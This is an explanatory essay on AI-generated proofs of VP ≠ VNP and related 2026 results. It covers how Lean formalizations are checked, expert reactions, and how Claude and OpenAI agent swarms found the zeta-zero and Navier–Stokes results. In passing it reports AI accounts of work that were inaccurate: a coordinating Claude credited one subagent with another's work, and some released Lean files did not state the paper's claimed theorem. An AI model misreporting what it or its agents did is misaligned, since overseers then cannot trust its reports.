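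Trying to prove in Lean, with the same definitions, that the determinant has small circuits would catch both mistakes. The statement is false under the first definition and an open problem under the second, because nobody has found polynomial-size formulas for the determinant. No account mentions such a test in either company's files.

The final theorem is also safer if it mentions both VP and VNP and builds them from the same definition of a circuit. With the first definition, both classes would contain only polynomials of degree at most 1, so they would be equal. A model could then prove the lower bound for the permanent but not that the two classes differ.

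### Buzzard's tests

Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The post appeared on 12 November, eleven days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Buzzard's first step, before running any software, is to find the main theorem in the code and check whether it matches the main theorem in the paper.

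Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but will never accept a proof of it. People discover this kind of mistake as soon as they try to prove the theorem.

For some theorems the definitions are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, within more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition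 would probably have made the theorem false.

That reasoning is less reassuring for VP ≠ VNP. A lower bound is a claim that circuits cannot do something, so most mistakes that weaken the circuits make it easier to prove. Someone might forbid the reuse of results, require one method to generate the circuits for every $n$, or forget to allow arbitrary constants. The existence of a proof would not expose any of these mistakes. But the definitions should be far shorter than those for the classification, because they only need to cover polynomials, circuits, the limits on size and degree, and the sum over 0/1 values. An expert who knows Lean could probably compare them with Valiant's in an afternoon.

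Buzzard's next test is to compile the code oneself. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case it did damage. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof has less than 1 per cent as many lines and OpenAI's about 3 per cent, so far more people could run this test on them. Neither proof comes with a published report from someone like Buzzard who has compiled it.

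### AI readers

Anthropic left it to AI readers to check whether the statements matched. It has not disclosed how many readers there were or what they saw, and whether their judgment deserves much trust depends on such details.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of test problems in theoretical computer science, describes a careful way to organize AI readers. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original problem. A panel that doesn't see the Lean code then compares this translation with the original problem, looking for differences in assumptions, conclusions and bounds. A second panel reads the code and looks for ways to satisfy the statement trivially. Each panel has three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and a statement passes only if at least two copies of each model approve it on both panels.

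This method would probably catch the first mistake in the circuit example, since a faithful translation would mention only multiplication by a rational number. It might miss the second, because even a correct description of a tree could sound like an ordinary circuit to a reader who doesn't think about reuse. Using models from two companies helps because they are less likely than copies of one model to miss the same mistakes, but both learned from much the same textbooks.

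A human reader could add a more independent check with little effort. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on building mathematical models from data, Claude Code helped write the Lean code, and the authors themselves compared the Lean statements with their original results.

### Problems in earlier AI-written Lean proofs

OpenAI's October release shows that Lean code does not always prove the theorem in the paper it accompanies. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results released with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suspects it published while some of the Lean versions were incomplete.

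*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which uses the October release as data, points out that a Lean check can be sound and still fail to certify the claim it accompanies. The missing border bound in OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP proof is a milder case, because the Lean code does prove the main theorem.

The same release offers a little evidence in Lean's favour. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This could easily be luck, since more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code and a single error seems to account for all three withdrawals.

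The October refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had subtler gaps. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a slightly slower algorithm than its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$ in the exponent of the running time. The slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis, because the factor multiplying $n$ in the exponent shrinks to zero either way. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, a volunteer, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcements and reported on 6 November that further Lean proofs had closed most of it.

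For Anthropic's refutation, the AI readers were copies of the models that wrote the Lean code. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Toledo, whose own additions came from Claude agents, wrote that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem."

Outsiders found a real gap within hours, which suggests that publishing the code is a useful safeguard even when a company appoints no reviewer. VP ≠ VNP should be less exposed to this problem because it concerns arithmetic circuits, which are simple mathematical objects. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns running time, which depends on a model of a computer.

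### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Even when the final theorems match, the Lean code may prove them by a different argument. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a model to translate a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. Their proof used the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x = 0$ it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean had checked the model's corrected proof and not the one they supplied.

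Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses $m + 5$. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. The weaker Lean bound was evidently enough for the final theorem, so the difference affects only readers who want to rely on the lemma as printed.

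In the post of 24 November, Aaronson wrote that Lean certifies the VP ≠ VNP proofs well beyond the standard that journals normally require, and predicted that people would cite unused code or slight deviations from the text as reasons to dismiss them. The next day, Aaronson called a minor discrepancy between the Lean and informal proofs a "triviality" that does not undo a result. By then Aaronson was treating any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic as correct unless there was information to the contrary.

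This is compatible with what Bastounis and colleagues found about whether the theorems are true. If the Lean theorem is Valiant's conjecture, a faulty lemma in the paper does not make the conjecture false. But the reply works only for differences in the argument. A difference in a definition or in the final statement would change what Lean proved, and the 38 October files show that this happens in practice. No one has reported such a difference for either VP ≠ VNP proof.

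Differences between the paper's argument and the Lean code could still help explain how the proofs came about. Claude reportedly wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language before converting it into Lean. It would have had to fix any gaps during the conversion, and the fixes might appear only in the code. Comparing the paper's lemmas with those in the 324 files could show how close to correct the argument was before Lean checked it, unless someone had already revised the paper to match the code.

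## How complexity theorists have read the proofs

Experts began to comment within about a day, too soon for anyone to have worked through the two papers' 100 pages. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity went online less than 21 hours after Anthropic's files, and Aaronson's followed about five hours later. Both writers treat the conjecture as proved. Fortnow ranks the theorem, for now, as the year's most important result in computational complexity, and outlines Anthropic's argument but not OpenAI's. Aaronson compares the two papers but says he understands little of them so far, and refers readers to Fortnow's post for more.

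### How far the reading has gone

The magazine *New Scientist* asked three researchers in Britain for their views, which 张 relayed on 26 November. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. Gur called the results a powerful tool for studying why some computations are hard, but said researchers still have to find out how widely the tool applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford said settling P versus NP would still take new mathematical methods. Ben Livshits of Imperial College London commented more generally on AI's ability to do research-level work.

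None of the three refers to a particular step, so their remarks don't show how much of either paper they had read. Gur's view seems to conflict with Fortnow's outline, in which every tool is decades old. Both can be right if the proofs combine the tools in a new way, since nobody had used them to prove a superpolynomial bound before.

Experts also had much else to read. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the start of the turmoil to mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. By November even major results could pass almost unnoticed. Aaronson cites a preprint in which Yupan Liu, with help from AI, determined the exact power of quantum interactive proofs with two messages. In 2025 it would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory, but within days of its appearance Aaronson had to make an effort to remember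 it.

On 3 December, Quanta Magazine reported that the two proofs had resolved Valiant's conjecture. Neither that article nor the later posts by Fortnow and his co-blogger Bill Gasarch mention an error, a simpler proof, a seminar or an exposition by a human expert. Aaronson had invited experts to tell him about any real technical problem. Ten days without a reported error would be stronger evidence that the proofs are correct if many people had read the papers closely.

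### The results of 24 November

On the evening after the two releases, OpenAI published two more lower bounds in algebraic complexity. One is on $\omega$, the exponent of matrix multiplication. The other is on the number of linear gates needed to compute the Fourier transform, which converts $N$ samples of a signal into $N$ frequencies. A linear gate multiplies two quantities by constants and adds the results.

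| Problem | Best method before October 2026 | OpenAI in October | OpenAI on 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Below 2.37117 | At most 2.25 | Exactly 2.25 |
| Linear gates for the Fourier transform | About $N \log N$ | Slightly fewer | $N(\log N)^{1/2+o(1)}$ |

In both cases the lower bound was the surprise. Many researchers expected $\omega$ to be 2, and Aaronson was shocked that a model could prove it was any larger. Gasarch had thought in October that the true value might be 2.25, because it is a simple number, but never considered that someone might prove it. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch compares this with the ancient problem of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people believed for centuries was impossible, though they didn't know what a proof of impossibility would look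 like.

Gasarch also gives the exact bound. Over any field and for every $n$, a circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. A standard argument shows why this holds for every $n$. Suppose some circuit needed fewer for one particular $n$. After removing the divisions, one can split each multiplication into at most two products of an expression in the first matrix and an expression in the second, which gives fewer than $n^{2.25}$ products in total. The same method works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one could apply it to blocks, then to blocks within blocks, and the exponent would fall below 2.25.

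Another classical argument carries the bound over to the determinant. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & A & 0 \\ 0 & I & B \\ 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are any two $n \times n$ matrices and $I$ is the identity matrix. Its determinant is 1, and its inverse has the product $AB$ in the top right corner. The partial derivatives of a determinant give the entries of the inverse, and by the Baur–Strassen method they cost only a constant factor more than the determinant itself. A fast circuit for determinants would therefore multiply matrices equally fast, so determinants need at least on the order of $n^{2.25}$ operations. As recently as 2024, nobody could prove even $n^2 \log n$.

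It is unclear whether these results share methods with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson and Gasarch discuss them together but don't say that they do. The asymptotic spectrum is a plausible link, because Strassen developed it partly to study matrix multiplication. But the commentators associate it with Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, while the new bounds are OpenAI's. A shared diagonalization is less likely. A small circuit for the permanent would make every sum in VNP easy to compute, and a proof by contradiction can use that. A slightly faster way to multiply matrices has no consequences that strong.

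Neither theorem implies the other. The schoolbook method multiplies matrices in about $n^3$ operations, so matrix multiplication is in VP whatever its exact exponent.

The timing is weak evidence of a common method, because OpenAI released results from very different fields that day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a news feed, cites the mathematician Gil Kalai on papers that settle a problem about games of chance and the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns of overlap in large families of sets. This range suggests a broadly capable model more than one new technique.

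Human readers are at an early stage with the matrix result too. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper with a partial machine check.

### What the theorem implies about P versus NP

Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem rules out only one way in which NP problems could have turned out to be easy, through small arithmetic circuits for the permanent. Lowering the chance that P = NP from 5 to 4 per cent makes sense if he thought that about a fifth of that chance involved such circuits.

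Other readers draw too strong a conclusion about P and NP. A fast program for permanents would prove that P = NP, but nobody knows whether P = NP would give a fast program for permanents. Gil (2026) reverses the known implication in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, writing that P can now equal NP only if some trick with the bits of the input computes permanents faster than addition and multiplication can. The permanent counts solutions, and counting may remain hard even if finding a solution is easy. Fortnow mentions a theorem by Seinosuke Toda that suggests how much harder counting could be. It shows that a fast way to count would give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes with NP near the bottom.

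The field with two elements shows how close the theorem comes to a result about ordinary computation and what is still missing. In this field, addition is XOR and multiplication is AND, so an arithmetic circuit has the same gates as a Boolean one. But an arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answers when the inputs are 0s and 1s. For example, $x^2$ and $x$ are different polynomials that agree on 0 and 1, so a Boolean circuit can use either one.

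Anthropic's bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial holds over this field. The polynomial's value on 0s and 1s gives the parity of the number of round trips through a network that visit every node exactly once. If the bound also held for circuits that are correct only on 0s and 1s, no polynomial-size Boolean circuit could compute this parity. That would be a huge advance, but it wouldn't prove P ≠ NP, because it too concerns counting round trips rather than deciding whether one exists.

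### How soon a proof might come

On 24 November, Aaronson had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take a day or more than a year. The bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform then appeared, and on 25 November Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far". Aaronson had never expected proving $\omega > 2$ to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, so the proof that $\omega > 2$ made a proof of P ≠ NP seem closer.

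That inference depends on the original comparison. If the two problems are about equally hard, a model that solved one may soon solve the other. But the proof may show that experts had overestimated the difficulty of the matrix problem, in which case it is weaker evidence about P versus NP. All the new lower bounds are for arithmetic circuits, whose outputs are polynomials with coefficients and a rank to analyse. The pace of discovery is evidence that experts' sense of difficulty has become unreliable, but it doesn't provide a method for proving lower bounds on Boolean circuits.

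Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP "by man or machine". *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, uses the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails at some such problem, including neural networks with any weights. Fortnow sees no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to asking many cavemen to get to the moon.

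The proofs of VP ≠ VNP ruled out every small arithmetic circuit, with any constants, so the need to rule out every algorithm is not a convincing obstacle by itself. A commenter named Patrick makes a similar objection using the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Centuries ago it might have seemed unprovable, because a proof has to exclude every arrangement, but mathematicians proved it with tools that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick adds that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of research in months. Someone who is sure that AI will fail would then have to be equally sure that people would fail in hundreds of years. The caveman comparison has the same weakness, since people did get to the moon once they had developed the technology, and the dispute is about how long it takes to develop the necessary tools now.

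Fortnow's point about methods is stronger. His example of testing circuits for zero showed that a question that is easy for arithmetic circuits can be NP-complete for Boolean ones. Techniques that rely on the simplicity of polynomials may therefore not work in the Boolean case. Kanade's remark that new methods are necessary supports this, and Gur leaves the question open.

The known Boolean bounds are also tiny. *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), from November, gives a bound of about 2.4 times the input size for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It cites a bound of $4n - O(\log n)$ for another explicit function. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require a bound that exceeds every power of $n$.

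Such a gap shows that current techniques are weak, but it gives little information about when someone will find better ones. The arithmetic record looked much the same in the summer of 2026, when the best lower bound for the permanent was only slightly larger than the number of matrix entries. By the end of November the bound was superpolynomial.

A Boolean version of the matrix multiplication bound would be a useful early test. Two $n \times n$ matrices of 0s and 1s contain $2n^2$ bits, so a bound of order $n^{2.25}$ would grow faster than the input, unlike the Boolean bounds above. Gasarch says well-informed people expect this bound to be true but to remain unproved for a long time, then advises readers to wait 35 days. The joke reflects how fast results had been arriving, and Gasarch gives no other reason to expect a quick proof. If a proof appears soon, it will weaken Fortnow's case considerably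 by showing that lower bounds can carry over from arithmetic to ordinary computation.

Fortnow's claims about what the November proofs provide are therefore well supported, but his claims about the next few decades are less so. Aaronson's forecast allows better for surprises, but he bases it on a feeling and gives no date.

### Correct proofs and understood proofs

A proof is correct if every step follows from earlier ones. Understanding it also requires knowing why it works and what else the same idea could prove. For example, the argument for the permanent has to fail for the determinant, which has small circuits. Someone who understood Anthropic's proof could identify the step that fails for the determinant, and could probably also judge whether the method might work for Boolean circuits. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson identifies that step, and their disagreement about P versus NP stems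 partly from how little anyone understands the proofs.

Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that pursuing the proxy for its own sake harms mathematics.

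OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, from the same month, showed what worried the complexity theorists. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still working through it on 23 September and found it close to incomprehensible. Tao was later harsher on the podcast *Hard Fork*, calling big technology companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" because the proofs come without understanding. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Tao does not oppose AI in mathematics, and that he predicts a "Big Math" in which teams of people and AI map thousands of problems at once.

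The medallists' argument applies unusually well to VP ≠ VNP. Most experts already believed the classes differ, so the answer taught them little. They wanted a proof mainly because they hoped its methods would help with P versus NP, and those methods are of little use until people understand them. By contrast, a correct proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication is valuable even if nobody can follow it, because researchers who were looking for an algorithm with exponent 2 now know that there isn't one.

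Aaronson accepts that understanding the solutions might take years but is more hopeful, comparing this period to Galileo's first use of a telescope. The new theorems are like observations, which can come before the theory that explains them. Aaronson also notes a loss, because the old questions are now getting answers instead of gradually yielding the clues that often led to new theory. Geometric complexity theory grew out of the effort to separate the permanent from the determinant, and mathematicians will now have to justify it by other uses.

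Another response is to change what mathematicians reward. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, argues that the flood of AI results should make the field rethink how it decides which questions and answers matter, with people at the centre. Kurt Gödel described a similar division of labour in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, as 新智元 recounts. He wrote that if a machine could find proofs quickly enough, it could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. That would include whether VP equals VNP, but not why the two differ or whether the difference matters for other problems.

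OpenAI's October plan to have outside experts organize groups around new results was a practical step towards understanding them, and one of that month's results shows that understanding can come quickly. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) appeared on 27 October, three weeks after OpenAI released its method. It explained the result for human readers and gave an explicit algorithm. By that standard, the lack of a similar exposition of VP ≠ VNP by early December is not a sign of trouble. However, a lower bound may be harder to explain than an algorithm, because readers can't run it on an example to see how it works. Neither paper has a named human author who could give a seminar on it, so any exposition will probably have to come from someone who learns the proof from the text.

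## What better documented AI proofs show about the process

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much more about some of their other 2026 proofs than about VP ≠ VNP. These cases show how the companies organize a search for a proof, what people do during it and how much computing it takes. Anthropic's August result on the Riemann zeta function is the most fully documented, and its record includes the working notes of a subagent that found a key idea.

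### How Claude found the zeta result

The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a vertical line called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros, and Claude raised that to 67.2 per cent.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The two sessions used a total of 31 million output tokens.

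The details come from Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs without human editing. The logs make it more reliable than a model's own recollection. In two places, the logs showed that the copy of Claude in charge of the session had credited one subagent with another's work.

This coordinating copy did almost no mathematics. It wrote each subagent a brief with a target, a list of earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome. A subagent saw only its brief and those reports. In nearly every research brief, the coordinating copy also required the subagent to test its arguments on functions that resemble the zeta function but violate the Riemann hypothesis. An argument that "proves" the hypothesis for such a function must contain a mistake, so the test eliminated many bad ideas quickly.

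*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) quotes the start of the second session, when Sumner told Claude to resume its work and take "a big leap of faith". Claude replied that the lack of a proof was not "a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". It had reread the 106 ideas that survived the first session's tests and found no partial proof among them. After more urging, it began a broad search in which almost every line of inquiry failed.

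One of the failures led to the proof. Zeros off the critical line come in pairs at the same height. A formula of André Weil can be used to compute, from the primes, a symmetric matrix that reflects the zeros in a chosen range of heights. Rotating the coordinates makes this matrix diagonal, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. Each distinct zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and each pair off the line adds at most one positive and one negative. A subagent had found negative eigenvalues in a related calculation, so the coordinator proposed using them to bound the number of zeros off the line and gave the task to a subagent called E2.

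Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the transcript of E2's three-and-a-half-hour run on the night of 3 August. The transcript leaves out E2's private reasoning, but readers can follow most of the argument because the brief required E2 to write its working into files.

E2 read the earlier reports for a few minutes, then wrote nothing for half an hour. At 22:18 UTC, before calculating anything, it noted that the plan could not work. All the zeros the calculation could reach lie on the line, so the true number of negative eigenvalues in that range is zero. "There is nothing to fit", it wrote. A larger number would not have helped either, because it would have proved that at least that many pairs lie off the line, and the plan needed an upper limit.

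E2 ran the calculation anyway, and the first test produced 33 negative eigenvalues. When E2 counted the eigenvalues a different way, all 33 disappeared. They were small numerical errors that one step of the first method had magnified.

At 23:48, after another long silence, E2 wrote down a new plan, which was to count the positive eigenvalues instead. Suppose the range contains $N$ zeros, counting repeated ones, with $s$ distinct zeros on the line and $p$ distinct pairs off it. If the matrix has $n_+$ positive eigenvalues, then

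$$n_+ \le s + p \quad\text{and}\quad N \ge s + 2p, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 2n_+ - N.$$

It remained to show that many eigenvalues are positive. By a standard inequality, $n_+$ is at least the square of the sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Both sums can be worked out from the primes, and up to small errors they are $N$ and $\frac43 N$. This gives

$$n_+ \ge \frac{N^2}{\frac43 N} = \tfrac34 N \quad\text{and therefore}\quad s \ge \tfrac12 N.$$

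At least half of the zeros are therefore on the line, which already beat the record. E2 checked the fraction ¾ numerically at three increasing heights and got 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757. It also listed the ways it might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new".

The coordinator told Sumner that "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three reviewers, also copies of Claude. Each had to attack a different part and could not see the others' reports. They found one real gap and a way to close it. Another subagent re-proved the step about the primes without seeing E2's version, and another searched the literature. The main fact E2 needed about the primes was already in a published paper, but nobody seemed to have used it this way.

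Sumner then wrote "Push it to ⅔", a request the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. The coordinator briefed a new subagent on what the first argument had lost and recommended a method for recovering it. The subagent's experiments contradicted part of the brief, and it found a different method. Its starting point is that $(\mu - 1)^2 \ge 0$, so $\mu^2 \ge 2\mu - 1$ for every eigenvalue $\mu$. If all the zeros were on the line, at most $s$ eigenvalues would be nonzero. Adding up the inequality for those $s$ eigenvalues gives

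$$\tfrac43 N \ge 2N - s, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge \tfrac23 N.$$

The subagent proved a matrix inequality that gives the same bound even if some zeros are off the line. A better choice of test functions later raised the bound from two thirds to 67.2 per cent.

A technical fault stopped the subagent four minutes after it saved its proof of the matrix inequality. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the subagent to finish the argument. One reviewer found its own proof of the inequality in under two minutes. Another was almost certain of the inequality but gave the whole theorem only about a 40 per cent chance of being correct, because the theorem also depended on the earlier work with the primes. After reviewing the final draft, the coordinator said that a person should read it next.

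Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version. Of the 60 subagents, two had found the key ideas, 30 had tried other approaches without success and 13 had reviewed results. Sumner contributed mostly short messages. He also suggested three research directions, but none led to the theorem. Anthropic's announcement does not mention these suggestions.

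### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

The same month, Claude translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a task that needed organization more than discovery. Anthropic used an internal research model roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens.

Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The run succeeded after the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements as a network and shows which ones still need proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics or Lean. They also occasionally set priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Such an instruction contains no proof,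 but only someone who knows the subject could give it.

The published excerpts of Claude's reasoning show that it was poor at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. An agent estimated that a step in another part of the proof would take weeks, but it took a little over two hours because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

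The excerpts also show the value and limits of having copies of a model check each other's work. On the last day, Claude noticed that it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, and corrected the argument. Less than three hours later, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved by making the same kind of mistake, and the lemma turned out to be false. Claude then decided to post a correction.

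The work on the Riemann hypothesis itself is much less well documented. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relays Alpöge's announcement of 20 November that he had got Anthropic models to prove the generalized version. 新智元's dates would mean the work took six weeks, but no other account confirms them. The number of agents, the cost and Alpöge's mathematical contribution are undisclosed. Although the problem is the most famous among these cases, the missing details make it poor evidence of how independently Claude can work.

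### OpenAI's smaller runs

A cycle double cover of a network is a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces use each of its edges twice. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* (2026) proves that every network has such a cover unless it contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the network in two. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations.

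OpenAI published the full instructions in *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*. They contain no plan for a proof, but they do tell the model to assume that one exists. Most of the text is about managing the search:

- Start with very different approaches, and don't tell most agents which one is currently in favour.
- Group the agents by the mathematical idea they are using, and move some elsewhere if too many choose the same one.
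- Mark an approach as blocked if it stalls at a missing lemma as hard as the original problem, and return to it only with a new idea.
- Share ideas only after separate agents have developed them far enough to show their strengths and gaps.
- Check every candidate proof for specific errors, such as closed walks that repeat an edge and so are not true cycles.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* described the secret as telling the AI to believe in itself. That fits Sumner's messages better than OpenAI's prompt, which contains no praise. The prompt forbids the model to return a partial result and tells it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The model had a proof long before the eight hours were up.

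OpenAI disclosed little about how it produced its ten results of early August, apart from the price. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that it used an internal version of Astra, its upcoming major model at the time, and spent less than 2,000 dollars on each problem at the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the ten results is the lower bound of order $n^2 \log\log n$ for the permanent, so at least one step in the same area as VP ≠ VNP was cheap. OpenAI says it continues to evaluate its models on open research problems during development, so a famous theorem can come out of what began as a routine test.

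### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations was on a different scale. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

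The model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and had been in training only since 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they decided to try their model on all the open ones. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two stating that the fluid always stays smooth and two that it can break down. OpenAI gave them to separate groups of agents. It also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

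The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding assistant Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with others. Partway through the run, OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model. The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

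The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI does not report that anyone supplied a mathematical idea, but its staff decided which problems to try, when to concentrate on one, and when to share results between groups. The senior mathematician in a university research group would normally make these decisions.

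The rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had proved that a fluid without friction can break down under a smooth outside force, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. Axios reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a research direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material they had entered into Codex played a role. He also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for Anthropic. OpenAI says that in the same talks it offered to release the results together and recognize the pair's priority.

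OpenAI has since acknowledged that they were first on the Euler equations with an outside force. Its own Euler result has no outside force, and Scientific American reports that Bubeck said the model had used totally different means. These differences are evidence against copying. OpenAI also didn't need a leak to choose its direction, because it tried all four official versions, and Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published work on fluids with an outside force. OpenAI admits that the rumour affected the decision to spend millions of dollars, and it could not entirely rule out an indirect influence through training data.

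### The common pattern

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Model | Agents | Time | Computing | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta function | Unreleased Claude | About 60 in the second session | A day and a half for the second session | 31 million output tokens in both sessions | Target, encouragement, a few suggestions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Internal, comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | Goal and priorities |
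| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic models | Undisclosed | Reportedly six weeks | Undisclosed | A mathematician took part; details undisclosed |
| Cycle double cover | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 64 | Just under an hour | Undisclosed | One detailed prompt |
| Ten August results | Internal version of Astra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Under 2,000 dollars each | Undisclosed |
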